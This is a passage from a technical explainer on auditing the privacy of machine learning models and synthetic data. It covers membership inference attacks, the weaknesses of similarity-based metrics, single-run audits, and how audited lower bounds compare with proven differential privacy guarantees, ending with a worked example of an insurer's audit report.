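A developer who audits its own model can obtain comparable non-members by holding out data at random before training, but the result depends on whether it holds out individual emails or whole people. If it assigns each email at random, about half of Alex's emails end up in the training data. The model learns Alex's style and the names of Alex's friends from those emails, which also makes the held-out half easier to predict. Accuracy near 50% in this audit means that adding one more of Alex's emails makes little difference. To find out whether the model reveals that any of Alex's emails were in the data, the developer has to assign each person at random, and include or hold out all of that person's emails together.

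Formal guarantees that cover each email are also weaker for a person who wrote many. With δ at zero, an ε of 2 per email becomes an ε of 500 for a person with 250 emails. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model on the Enron emails with an ε of 2 per email and a very small δ. Their attack on senders still had an AUC of 0.65, down from 0.88 without differential privacy. Limiting how much each user contributes can help more directly. For news sites with a planted phrase, the AUC fell from 0.77 with 100 articles per site to almost chance with five.

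When a membership inference attack performs near chance on single documents, the result is only about the effect of including one document. The rest of the training data stays the same, including the author's other documents and any copies of the same information. An author with a thousand documents in the data may still be easy to detect.

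## What does a failed attack on released synthetic data show?

If a hospital trains a generator on patient records but releases only the artificial records it produces, an attacker can't query the model for the probability of Alex's record or prompt it with the start of Alex's file. The attacker has only a fixed sample of output, which the hospital drew without targeting Alex.

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder the attack is with only the synthetic text than with access to the model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on film reviews or news articles that contained canaries, and had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size. For canaries that each appeared 12 times, an attack using the model's probabilities had an AUC of at least 0.91, while the best attack using only the synthetic text reached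 0.62 to 0.74. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the text as through the model.

Keeping the model private therefore helps, but it doesn't limit what the synthetic data can reveal, because a generator can still output a record it has memorised. If the developer trained the generator with differential privacy, the proven ε also applies to the synthetic data, because data generated from a model can't reveal more about the training records than the model itself does. Without such a proof, the organisation has to test the synthetic data.

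### Distance to the closest record

Many organisations assess the privacy of synthetic data without running an attack. They assume that a generator that has memorised its training data will produce records unusually close to that data. The usual measure is the distance to the closest record (DCR), which is small if a record has a near-copy in another dataset.

Good artificial patients resemble real ones, so some closeness is normal. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes a comparison to allow for this:

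1. The developer sets aside half of the real records before training.
2. For each synthetic record, the developer finds the closest training record and the closest held-out record.
3. The developer calculates the share of synthetic records that are closer to the training data. A share near 50% counts as evidence that the generator has not copied.

Another version measures how far the synthetic records and the held-out records are from the training data, then compares the 5th percentile of each set of distances. The synthetic data passes if its 5th percentile is at least as large as that of the held-out records.

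Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, surveyed 12 companies that sell synthetic data. All of them used similarity-based tests or filters, and five did not offer differential privacy. They also constructed datasets that expose sensitive records but still pass the percentile version of the similarity test. One is an exact copy of the held-out records, which are half of the sensitive data. It passes because its distances to the training data are the same as the held-out data's. Another contains a near-copy of every outlier in the training data, plus one harmless record repeated so often that it determines the 5th percentile.

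Nobody would release those files, but real generators produce data with the same problem. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, trained three older types of table generator on three datasets and produced more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed a strict check that combined three similarity tests. They then attacked the data with shadow models:

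1. The attacker trains 1,000 generators on similar data, half of them with Alex's record included, and has each produce a synthetic dataset.
2. For each dataset, the attacker counts how many synthetic records match Alex's on various combinations of attributes, such as age and occupation.
3. A classifier learns from these counts to recognise the datasets whose generators trained on Alex's record.
4. The attacker applies the classifier to the released dataset.

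Yao and colleagues trained one of the generators on 1,000 US census records and attacked every record. All the synthetic datasets had passed the check, but the attack's AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 records and at least 0.6 for 200. In the combination of generator and training set where the most datasets failed the check (12%), excluding those datasets did not meaningfully change the attack's success.

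The most exposed record belonged to the only person in the census data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". When the generator trained on this record, 92% of the synthetic datasets contained that country; otherwise, none did. An attacker who looks for the country would be right about 96% of the time. The distance check misses this because the country is only one of 15 attributes. The synthetic records that contained it were not the closest to the real person's record.

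Theresa Stadler and colleagues had already found in 2022 that outliers are especially vulnerable, in what Yao and colleagues call the first systematic evaluation of membership inference on synthetic tables. But the problem extends beyond outliers and older generators. Yao and colleagues also tested two diffusion models for tables, and all 20 datasets passed the distance check. On most of them, an attack that used only generated data identified more than 5% of the members without a false positive. Each test had only 200 non-members, so the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. But a useless attack would on average identify only 0.5% of members before its first false positive, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

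#### When the check itself leaks

A similarity check uses the training data, so its result can reveal information about that data. Ganev and De Cristofaro consider a provider that lets customers submit a synthetic dataset and see what share of its records exactly match a training record. An attacker submits a dataset, adds Alex's record and submits it again. If the number of matches rises, Alex's record was in the training data. A more elaborate attack on the same kind of service fully recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data. Training the generator with differential privacy does not prevent these attacks, because the check adds no noise.

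These attacks do not work against a hospital that runs the check once and keeps the scores private. But even then, deleting synthetic records that match real ones can leak information. According to the 2021 proposal, if the synthetic dataset is large enough, the absence of Alex's exact record would show that it had been in the training data.

### Three attacks on synthetic text

For text, similarity search is the closest equivalent of the distance check. In Meeus and colleagues' version, the attacker compares a canary with every synthetic text and averages the 25 highest similarities. They measured similarity by shared words, and also by comparing embeddings, which reflect meaning.

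Their second attack fits a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, to the synthetic text. The probability that word b follows word a is

(number of times "a b" occurs + 1) / (number of times a occurs + V)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along the canary gives its score. Suppose "canal" occurs 1,000 times in the synthetic text and V is 9,000. If "canal dispute" occurs three times, its probability is 0.04%, and if training on Alex's email raises that to five times, it is 0.06%. The change is tiny, but a 50-word canary has 49 such pairs.

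Similarity search had an AUC of about 0.6 and the bigram model 0.74 when the canaries were ordinary film reviews. The figures were up to 0.59 and 0.68 for news articles. Meeus and colleagues counted how much of each 50-word canary appeared in about 685,000 words of synthetic text. On average, 29.6 of its word pairs appeared at least once if the canary was in the training data, and 28.0 if it was not. Sequences of eight words almost never appeared in either case. The generator was hardly copying the canaries, so there were few near-copies to find.

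#### Attacking a model trained on the synthetic data

Mitchell and colleagues expected an influence too diffuse even for word pairs. Their attack on synthetic data turns it back into an attack on a model:

1. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails with half of the canaries planted in them, as in their audit of the model itself.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote 100,000 synthetic emails, all from the prompt "Write an email thread with 1 message."
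3. They took a fresh copy of the original Gemma model and fine-tuned it on the synthetic emails, going through them five times. This is the attack model.
4. They scored the planted and held-back canaries with the same formula as in that audit, but put the attack model in place of the fine-tuned one.

The table shows results for this attack and the bigram attack on the same synthetic emails. Mitchell and colleagues treat a μ above 1.35 as a concerning leak.

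| Canaries | Copies of each | μ, bigram | μ, attack model | TPR at 1% FPR, bigram | TPR at 1% FPR, attack model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 10 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 10 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Real emails | 10 | 0.23 | 1.45 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Temperature 2 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.1% | 2.8% |

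The attack model, which had trained only on synthetic emails, identified a third of the temperature-2 canaries at a false positive rate of 1%. It also detected real emails, and when given the first 50 tokens of a planted canary, it could sometimes complete the next ten. An auditor who had run only the bigram attack would have concluded that the synthetic emails revealed almost nothing.

Suppose Alex's email about a canal dispute makes a few hundred of the synthetic emails slightly more likely to mention barges, permits or angry neighbours. None of them resembles Alex's email, so similarity search finds nothing. The bigram model isn't pretrained and counts only adjacent words, so it can't connect "barge" with "canal". A pretrained language model already associates these words, and fine-tuning can add up many small changes in the same direction. Mitchell and colleagues give the same explanation,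 but their experiment shows only that the attack works better, not which traces it uses.

The comparison calls for some caution. Mitchell and colleagues did not run similarity search, because Meeus and colleagues had found it weaker than the bigram attack. They also ran the bigram attack on one synthetic dataset, whereas Meeus and colleagues strengthened it by comparing each score with scores from four reference models. Mitchell and colleagues' pseudocode lists the planted canaries among the inputs for training the attack model, which would reveal the answers the attack is meant to infer. However, their text describes training on the synthetic emails alone, and the low scores for canaries with three copies fit that description.

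The attack model also failed to find a concerning leak when each canary appeared only three times. This is better evidence of low leakage than a failed bigram attack would be, but it applies only to a dataset of 100,000 synthetic emails. Mitchell and colleagues did not test how the size of the dataset affects the result.

### Running every known attack on a table

*Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that runs up to 13 attacks on synthetic tables and reports the strongest result. The attacker has the synthetic data and sometimes a reference sample of similar real records, but knows nothing about the generator. One attack, for example, divides the density of synthetic records around Alex's record by the density of reference records there. A high ratio suggests that the generator produces too many records like Alex's.

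Ward and colleagues tested nine generators on 48 datasets. The strongest attack's AUC averaged between 0.54 and 0.59, depending on the generator, and the generators with the most realistic data tended to leak the most. The most successful attack, Gen-LRA, had the highest AUC on only about a quarter of the synthetic datasets, so an auditor who used it alone would often have underestimated the leakage. The share of records closer to the training data was again a poor predictor of leakage, explaining only about 5% of the variation in the strongest attack's AUC.

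Ward and colleagues say that if attackers can only choose from the attacks the defender knows, this search gives an "exact bound" on the leakage those attackers can achieve. This is true by definition if the auditor knows each attack's true success rate. In practice, the auditor estimates the rates from a limited number of records, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Ward and colleagues' smallest datasets had 500 records, and their split left only 50 non-members for the test.

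The assumption also excludes more than undiscovered attacks:

- An attacker may run a known attack with a better reference sample or different settings.
- An attacker may combine attacks. If two attacks each have an AUC of 0.76 and make independent errors, adding their scores can give an AUC of 0.84.
- An attacker who is interested only in Alex can use whichever attack works best on records like Alex's. The library reports the attack that works best on average.
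- The library leaves out published attacks that imitate the generator, including the kind Yao and colleagues used. Ward and colleagues argue that a developer can defeat these by keeping the generator's design secret, but then the bound also depends on the secret.

They acknowledge that a stronger attack may exist, so they recommend differential privacy. The library's result is a useful minimum for a developer to know before releasing data, but calling it an exact bound suggests protection it does not provide.

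### Generators with a privacy guarantee

Training a generator with differential privacy lets researchers compare a failed attack with a proven limit on privacy leakage. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro audited six implementations of three such generators in *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024), training 10,000 models for each experiment.

One of the generators, MST, counts how often values and pairs of values occur in the data, adds noise to the counts and samples artificial records that fit them. When MST had a proven ε of 4, the best attack on its synthetic data gave an empirical ε of 0.00, even for tiny datasets chosen to make leakage as easy as possible to detect. An attack that could read the noisy counts inside the model gave an empirical ε of 3.10.

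The attack on the model works because the attacker knows every other record and only has to determine whether Alex's is included. The attacker calculates the exact counts with Alex's record and checks how far the noisy counts are from them. If Alex's record was in the data, the differences come from noise alone. Generating the synthetic records adds a second round of randomness, which obscures much of this information. Annamalai and colleagues can't tell how much of the gap between attacks on the model and attacks on the synthetic data is due to real protection and how much to the weakness of current attacks on the data.

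Attacks on synthetic data can also fail to detect that a privacy guarantee is broken. The DPWGAN implementation that its developers had entered in a US government competition contained an error that invalidated its proven ε. Attacks on its synthetic data still gave an empirical ε of about zero. Annamalai and colleagues exposed the error only with an attack that inserted its own gradients during training.

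A suitable attack could detect other errors from the data. Four of the six implementations read the list of possible values directly from the private records without adding noise, so a rare value in the output can reveal a person, as "Holland-Netherlands" did. In 24 experiments on ordinary datasets, the attack that counts matching attributes found 16 violations, while an attack based on distance to the closest synthetic record found seven. In the nine cases the distance attack missed, its AUC was about 0.5, while the counting attack's was at least 0.95.

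An error like this might also explain one of Ward and colleagues' results. They tested PATE-GAN, another private generator, with ε = 1. On the ten datasets where attacks worked best, the average TPR was 19% with no false positives. An ε of 1 allows a TPR of at most about 2.7 times the FPR, so a TPR of 19% would require an FPR of at least about 7%. The result may be partly due to small test sets and to selecting the strongest attack and the ten worst datasets. But Annamalai and colleagues mention that researchers had already found a PATE-GAN implementation that read information directly from the private data, so a real violation is plausible.

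### The next dataset from the same generator

*Phantoms and Disclosures* points out that a released synthetic dataset is the output of a single run. Another run may reveal something this one did not. Suppose a hospital's generator gives one in 10,000 artificial patients a rare diagnosis that only Alex has. A dataset of 1,000 artificial patients will include the diagnosis about 10% of the time, so an audit of one dataset will probably miss the problem. If the hospital releases 20 such datasets, the chance that at least one includes it is 86%.

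Weak traces also add up across datasets, as they do across one author's documents. An attack with an AUC of 0.58 on one dataset could reach 0.86 on 25 datasets from the same generator if its errors were independent. The real gain will be smaller because all the datasets come from one model, and together they can't leak more than the model itself does. Ganev and De Cristofaro object to similarity tests partly because, under these tests, many datasets that each pass count as no riskier than one.

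A failed attack on one synthetic dataset is evidence about that dataset's privacy, and this evidence is only as strong as the attack. It is much weaker evidence about the generator. A hospital that plans further releases should also attack the generator directly, because anyone who has the generator can produce every dataset the hospital might release from it. A retrained generator needs a new audit, even if the patients are the same. A differential privacy guarantee for a trained generator covers any number of datasets sampled from it, but each retraining on the same patients adds to the total ε.

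## When is a near-chance result good evidence of protection?

A failed attack is evidence of protection only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a leaky model. An audit's power is the probability that it detects a leak of a given size if the leak exists. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to leak nothing or to leak enough for an attack to be right 51% of the time, and the audit finds nothing significant. If the audit had 80% power to detect that leak, the probability of the leak falls from 50% to about 17%. With 16% power, which is what 1,000 guesses provide, it falls only to 47%.

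### How many guesses does an audit need?

An attack that gets 500 of 1,000 guesses right has a measured accuracy of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 53%. To detect a true accuracy that is d above one half with 80% power, while raising a false alarm at most 5% of the time, an auditor needs roughly

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / d²

guesses. The 1.645 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the desired power.

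| True accuracy of the attack | Guesses needed for 80% power | Power with 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 155 | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 620 | 94% |
| 52% | 3,900 | 35% |
| 51% | 15,500 | 16% |
| 50.1% | 1.5 million | 6% |

The right measure can greatly reduce the number of guesses an audit needs. Suppose a model exposes one member in 1,000 with certainty and protects everyone else, so that the attack's accuracy is 50.05%. An auditor who looks only at accuracy needs about six million guesses to detect this. But if the attack never flags a non-member, the auditor can count the flags instead. Five flags would all turn out to be members by chance only once in 32 times, and to have an 80% chance of getting at least five, the auditor needs to test about 6,700 members and as many non-members.

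An auditor who wants to refute a claimed ε faces a further limit, because even a perfect attack can prove only so much. If an attack makes no mistakes in n trials with the record and n without it, each error rate could still be as high as about 3.7/n. Ignoring δ, the highest ε that the audit can establish with 95% confidence is then:

| Trials on each side | Highest ε the audit can establish |
|---|---|
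| 100 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

An audit with 1,000 trials on each side cannot produce an ε above 8 for any model, so a result below 8 is no evidence that the true ε is below 8.

Modi and colleagues examined how much correcting for chance weakens an audit. For audits with 200 to 10,000 models on each side, they compared the raw and corrected estimates of ε for every possible pair of error counts. With more models, the correction was smaller on average and reduced fewer positive estimates to zero. But at every audit size, some raw estimates as high as 2.4 fell to zero.

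These are cases like the one described earlier, where a threshold flags 11 models trained with the canary and one trained without it. The expected count could be as low as 5.5 with the canary and as high as 5.6 without it, whether each group has 200 models or 10,000. More models help only if they produce larger counts. If the attack flagged models at the same rates in groups of 10,000 as in groups of 200, it would flag 550 with the canary and 50 without it, and the corrected bound would be about 2.0.

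### Audits where the true ε is known

An auditor of a real model cannot check an estimate of ε against the true value, so Zareian Jahromi and colleagues tested audits on simple mechanisms whose ε they could calculate. They gave each of 400 invented identities a fixed list of 512 numbers. Each mechanism adds random noise to one identity's list and outputs the result, and the auditor tries to tell which of two identities it came from. With Laplace noise, the exact ε for two identities is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in their lists, divided by the scale of the noise. As a control, the researchers also gave all identities the same list, which makes ε zero.

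In the control, the attack's AUC was close to 0.5, as expected, but converting the raw error rates directly into ε gave an infinite value in 62% of the comparisons. Another method, which divides the distance between the two identities' average outputs by the spread of the outputs, gave a typical ε of 28.6 with 30 samples per identity and still 9.0 with 300. This is because two averages never match exactly in a finite sample, and the small differences add up over 512 numbers. When there was a real leak, a third method typically gave about a thousandth of the true ε.

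The only valid lower bounds came from held-out tests, which used half of the samples. None exceeded the true ε, but many were zero even when it was large. The table shows the smallest tested ε at which at least half of the bounds were above zero. The ε is the guarantee for all pairs of identities together, so many individual pairs had a lower one.

| Samples per identity | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
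|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64 | 256 |
| 100 | 16 | 128 |
| 300 | 16 | 64 |

With 30 samples per identity, a Gaussian mechanism with an ε of 32 would usually have produced a bound of zero, partly because there were too few samples and partly because the attack used a simple classifier. An ideal attack that knew the mechanism's exact probabilities detected leaks at smaller values of ε.

The same researchers also audited real face generators. On a set of celebrity photographs, the attack made no test errors for 11 of 20 pairs of people, but the bound on ε was zero for all 20 pairs. Each person had only nine or ten test images, and the researchers had to correct for estimating 80 error rates at once. After that correction, even ten trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of 52%.

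### Checking the attack and the canaries

Making more guesses doesn't help if an attack looks for leakage in the wrong place. To find out whether the attack works, an auditor can run it on a positive control, a model known to leak. Before running the label-only attack on their outlier filter, Modi and colleagues ran it on HAMP and reproduced the published TPR of 28.5% at an FPR of 0.1%. The attack's TPR on the filter was 0.95%.

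The control shows that their version of the attack worked, so a coding error probably doesn't explain the low figure. But 0.95% is more than nine times the FPR. With 500 canaries and 64 models, that is roughly 150 correct flags and 16 false ones, so the attack did find some leakage.

A positive control is most useful if it leaks about as much as the auditor wants to rule out. An audit that detects a very leaky model may still miss a small leak. Auditors can test how sensitive an audit is by planting canaries different numbers of times. In Mitchell and colleagues' audit of synthetic emails, for example, the attack succeeded on canaries with ten copies, which makes its weak result on those with three copies more informative.

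Attacking a model trained without any of the canaries is also worthwhile. If the attack still separates the "members" from the others, the two groups differ in some way unrelated to training.

The canaries should be at least as exposed as the most exposed real records. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend planting each canary at least as many times as the largest number of records one user can contribute. If the developer caps each user at 20 emails, each canary should appear at least 20 times, to represent a secret that a user repeats in every email. They suggest up to four times the cap to test secrets that a small group shares. They also recommend using several sets of canaries, because the most detectable ones often look least like real data. An auditor can also include some real records, and if these leak more than the canaries, the canaries are too weak.

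If strange canaries make the model worse at its job, Ponomareva and colleagues suggest training two models with the same settings and planting canaries only in the one to be audited. The audit then relies on the assumption that the released model would have behaved the same way, so they prefer a single model if possible.

### A threat model the developer can enforce

An audit may assume a weak attacker only if the developer can keep stronger ones out. Modi and colleagues point out that developers can often do this. A developer that calculates all the gradients itself and never publishes intermediate versions of the model can exclude attackers who insert gradients or watch the model change during training. An attacker of this kind defeated Modi and colleagues' filter but could not attack such a developer.

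The same assumption would be unsafe in federated learning. There, users' devices calculate the updates to a shared model, so a malicious user could send any update. A developer who plans to publish the weights also cannot rely on an audit of a chatbot that returns only text. Nobody can withdraw the weights once others have copied them, so an audit for that release has to cover attackers with permanent access.

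The auditor should also test the version the developer will release. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, further training can change the results of an audit, even if the additional data is not private, so they advise developers to generate synthetic data directly from the audited model.

### Auditing in a single training run

Few developers can afford to train a large generative model hundreds of times. The audit in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* gets many trials from one model:

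1. The auditor prepares a set of canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The auditor trains the model once and calculates a score for every canary.
3. The auditor guesses "member" for a chosen number of the highest scores and "non-member" for a chosen number of the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses and converts the count into a lower bound on ε.

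All the guesses are about the same model, so their errors may be related. The paper proves that the auditor can still calculate a valid bound. If δ is zero and the training procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy, the chance of getting at least v of r guesses right is no higher than it would be for r independent guesses, each correct with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The accuracy ceiling derived earlier lets an auditor reject any ε under which the observed number of correct guesses would be too unlikely. If δ is nonzero, the test needs a correction.

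If an attack guesses on all 1,000 canaries and gets 600 right, ε is at least 0.30 with 95% confidence. If it makes only its 100 most confident guesses and gets 95 right, ε is at least 2.2. The auditor has to fix the number of guesses in advance, or correct for trying several numbers.

The proof prevents false alarms, but it does not ensure that the audit will find a leak. Suppose a procedure publishes the exact number of canaries in the training data. An attacker who knows whether each of the other canaries was included can subtract to learn whether the last one was, so no finite ε holds. In a single-run audit with 1,000 canaries, the attacker knows none of the coin tosses that decide which canaries are included. If the published number is 510, the best strategy is to always guess "member", which is right 51% of the time and gives a lower bound of zero on ε. An audit with many runs would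 find the leak by keeping 999 canaries fixed and varying the last one.

Several later papers examine this loss of strength. *UniAud* (2025) reports that single-run audits lose power as the number of canaries grows and are much weaker with black-box than white-box access, so they may understate the risk. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats an audit as sending bits through a noisy channel, and identifies conditions under which a single run is or is not enough. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) notes that the original method can fail to give any meaningful result in some settings, and develops one that gives tight bounds for a broad range of guarantees.

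Single-run audits also tend to use weaker attacks. *Detectability without Interference* (2026), a study of canaries for these audits, uses the plain loss as its score because LiRA and RMIA need shadow models. Audits of fine-tuned language models can use the original model as a reference instead of shadow models.

Modi and colleagues ran a single-run audit on a classifier trained with ordinary DP-SGD and a proven ε of 10. They planted 500 wrongly labelled images, tried every combination of guess counts and reported the highest estimate, which was only 0.20. With the outlier filter, the highest estimate was 0.10. This difference is too small to be much evidence about the filter, and an estimate of 0.20 from such an audit is weak evidence that the true ε is far below 10.

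### What does an audit add to a weak guarantee?

Ponomareva and colleagues argue that audits are most useful when the proven ε is large. They strongly encourage audits for ε up to 10 and consider them essential above that. A guarantee at ε = 10 excludes very little, but the actual risk may be much lower than the guarantee allows, because the proof covers the worst possible dataset, assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model, and ignores some of the randomness in training. Nobody knows how to calculate a guarantee for realistic conditions, so an audit is the practical way to find out how much a realistic attacker can learn.

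They also cite the research on empirical privacy variance mentioned earlier, which found that models with the same proven ε can leak different amounts depending on the training settings. This can happen because the usual proof for DP-SGD depends on the noise, the share of records in each batch and the number of steps, but not on the learning rate. If the learning rate were zero, the model would never change and would reveal nothing about its training data, but its proven ε would be the same as if it had learned normally.

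An audit can therefore help a developer choose between two models with the same guarantee, but it compares only how well they resist the attacks it uses. Suppose both have a proven ε of 10 and the audit gives lower bounds of 0.5 and 3. The second model's true ε is at least 3, but the first model's could be as high or higher if its leakage is harder for these attacks to detect.

Ponomareva and colleagues suggest that audits can also help explain privacy to people who find ε hard to interpret. For example, they propose saying that tests have shown a model to be "incapable" of even approximately reconstructing realistic sensitive training data. That statement is easier to understand than an ε of 8, but it is stronger than a test can support. If an auditor tries to extract 3,000 planted records and recovers none, the attack's true success rate on such records could still be about 0.1%, and another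 attack might do better.

#### Empirical epsilon as a design target

Modi and colleagues propose that developers design training methods to lower the empirical epsilon while keeping the proven one unchanged. They call the empirical epsilon a moving target because the set of attacks will grow. They hope for a contest in which auditors look for new leaks and designers respond, and they think a method that keeps resisting attacks might lead theorists to prove why it does.

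A measure becomes less informative once people design for it. If a developer adjusts a model until a certain set of attacks fails, that failure is no longer independent evidence of privacy, because the developer may have removed only what those attacks detect. The outlier filter may be an example. Modi and colleagues designed their own attacks against it, but failed attacks by researchers who had no part in designing the filter would be stronger evidence.

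#### Privacy without a proof

Aerni and colleagues accept that a defence can be useful without a proof. They compare it with cryptography, where widely used tools such as the encryption method AES and the hash function SHA-3 have no proof of security. Alternatives exist whose security follows from a well-studied mathematical problem, but they are much less efficient. Some organisations already make the same trade-off in privacy by using differential privacy with an ε of about 50, which gives only a weak formal guarantee. Aerni and colleagues objected to the five defences they re-tested because the original tests had been too weak.

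The comparison with encryption supports relying on testing only if privacy defences are tested as thoroughly. The US standards agency NIST chose the AES encryption method in 2000 after a three-year public competition, and cryptographers have been attacking the same design ever since. A privacy defence usually has a much shorter record, and how much it leaks also depends on the training data, so a defence that has protected photographs of ships and horses may fail on patient records. If an encryption method turns out to have a weakness, its users can switch to another for new messages, but a developer cannot remove information about the training data from a model that has already been published.

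Critics of purely empirical privacy can also cite Aerni and colleagues' own results, in which DP-SGD with a meaningless guarantee generally resisted attacks better than the five defences. That supports the view that a method can protect data much better than its proof shows, but it also suggests that the most promising unproven defence is one theorists already understand well. A developer can add noise to DP-SGD until its guarantee is meaningful, but can't do this with the other five.

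### How a proof and an audit bracket the leakage

If a developer has a proof and an auditor has a valid lower bound, the true ε lies between them:

ε from the audit ≤ true ε ≤ ε from the proof

The lower bound holds with a stated confidence, usually 95%. The audit's lower bound and the proof's upper bound must use the same δ and the same unit of privacy. For example, an audit of single emails and a proof that covers all of a user's emails bound different quantities.

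The proven upper bound on ε and the audited lower bound must also apply to the same attacker. A proof that covers an attacker who sees every step of training also covers one who sees only the finished model. An audit's lower bound carries over only to attackers with at least as much access as the one tested. If an attack on the finished model shows that ε is at least 2, that bound also holds for an attacker who sees more. But if the attack needed to insert its own gradients, the bound does not carry over to an attacker who cannot insert them. The auditor therefore has to test attacks with realistic access to bracket the risk from realistic attackers.

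When the proven and audited values of ε are close, they give a good idea of the true ε. If the proof gives 8 and the audit gives 5.4, the developer can expect little protection beyond the guarantee. With a proven ε of 10 and an audit result of 0.2, the best attack with an FPR of 1% could have a TPR anywhere from about 1.2% to almost 100%. The conditions in this section help to judge where in that range the true TPR is likely to be. If the audit was powerful and its controls worked, known attacks probably pose little risk, but the proven ε is still 10.

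Only a better proof can lower that limit. Modi and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, in some situations, hiding the intermediate models provides much more privacy than the standard calculation allows for. Such results could narrow the range of possible privacy loss by lowering its upper end, while better attacks raise its lower end.

The upper limit is also reliable only if the code matches the proof. The usual calculation for DP-SGD assumes that each record has an independent chance of being in each batch, but most software shuffles the records and goes through them in order. Ponomareva and colleagues report that this can make the actual ε up to four times as high as the calculated one, so a stated ε of 8 could be 32. An audit would expose the error if it found an ε above 8, but a result of 3 would be consistent with both values.

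## What should an audit report besides accuracy?

Readers can judge a near-chance result only if they know how the auditor got it. The table lists what an audit report should include and the wrong conclusion that each item prevents.

| What to report | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The threat model and the unit of protection | A test of a text-only chatbot also covers people who have the weights, or a test of single emails covers someone who wrote fifty |
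| Every attack tried, with its settings and computing budget | A strong attack failed, when the auditor ran only a cheap one |
| How the auditor chose the final attack and threshold, and on what data | The luckiest of fifty results is a real leak, or the lowest of twenty belongs to a private model |
| TPR at a low FPR, with confidence intervals | Nobody is exposed, because average accuracy is near 50% |
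| Results on canaries and on the most exposed records | A patient with a rare disease is as safe as a typical one |
| A blind baseline that never uses the model | The model leaks, when the members and non-members differ for other reasons |
| A positive control | The model is private, when the attack has a bug or is too weak |
| Extraction results | The model can't reproduce its training data, because membership inference did badly |
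| The empirical epsilon beside any proven ε and δ | A measured 0.2 is a guarantee, or a proven 8 is the actual leakage |
| What the auditor did not test | The model resists those attacks too |

The auditor can settle the first three items before training starts, since the coin toss for the canaries has to happen then anyway. If a dated plan also fixes the attacks, the rule for choosing thresholds and the number of guesses, readers can see that nobody picked these to suit the results. The auditor can still depart from the plan, as long as they mention it in the report.

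The report should list the attacks the auditor ran, including those that failed, and specify how each was configured. LiRA with four shadow models is a much weaker test than LiRA with 128, and a reader can't tell from the name alone which one the auditor ran.

Counts are more useful than percentages. A TPR of 4% could mean the attack identified two members out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 14%, or 2,000 out of 50,000, with an interval from 3.8% to 4.2%. With the counts for members and non-members, a reader can also work out the attack's precision when members are rare.

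Auditors mostly use the blind baseline to catch false alarms, but it also matters when an attack fails. If the baseline is well above chance, any result is hard to interpret.

### One audit, reported twice

Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes an open language model on customers' emails to draft replies. Its privacy report is one sentence long: "Attack accuracy was 50.4%, so the data is protected."

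The accuracy figure is correct. The auditor ran the plain loss attack on one email from each of 10,000 customers, half of them in the training data, and 5,040 of the guesses were right. A full report on the same model could look like this.

The company trained the model on emails from 55,000 customers, using at most 20 from each. Before training, it held out all the emails of 5,000 other customers, chosen at random, and the auditor compared those customers with 5,000 chosen at random from the training data. The company used DP-SGD with a proven privacy guarantee of ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each email. Customers will use the model through a chatbot that returns only text. The auditor assumed a stronger attacker who sees the token probabilities, has the original model and already holds the customer's emails.

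The auditor also wrote 4,000 canaries, each an invented email with a random nine-digit policy number, and tossed a coin for each to decide whether to plant it. The planted canaries in one half of the set each appeared once, while those in the other half each appeared 20 times, to match the most emails one customer could contribute.

The auditor tried three attacks without shadow models: plain loss, zlib, and a comparison with the original model. The comparison did best on a separate set of customers and canaries, which the auditor also used to set thresholds that would flag about 1% of non-members. The next table gives the final results on the remaining records.

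| Test | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack, one email per customer | 53 of 5,000 | 49 of 5,000 | 0.8–1.4% |
| Comparison with original model, one email per customer | 85 of 5,000 | 51 of 5,000 | 1.4–2.1% |
| Same attack, all of a customer's emails | 210 of 5,000 | 52 of 5,000 | 3.7–4.8% |
| Same attack, 500 most unusual customers in each group | 61 of 500 | 6 of 500 | 9–15% |
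| Blind baseline, word counts only | 51 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 0.8–1.3% |
| Canaries planted once | 31 of 1,004 | 10 of 996 | 2.1–4.4% |
| Canaries planted 20 times | 240 of 991 | 9 of 1,009 | 22–27% |
| Positive control, canaries planted once | 402 of 1,004 | 11 of 996 | 37–43% |

The unusual customers are those whose emails the original model predicted worst, and the auditor picked them before training. Because this group had only six false positives, its true false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. The positive control is a second model the company trained the same way but without noise.

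To estimate ε, the auditor made 200 guesses about the canaries planted once and got 130 right. The number of guesses was fixed in advance. With 95% confidence, the true ε for a single email is at least 0.36, and the proof shows that it is at most 8. For a customer with 20 emails, the proven upper bound rises to about 160, which is too high to rule out anything of practical interest.

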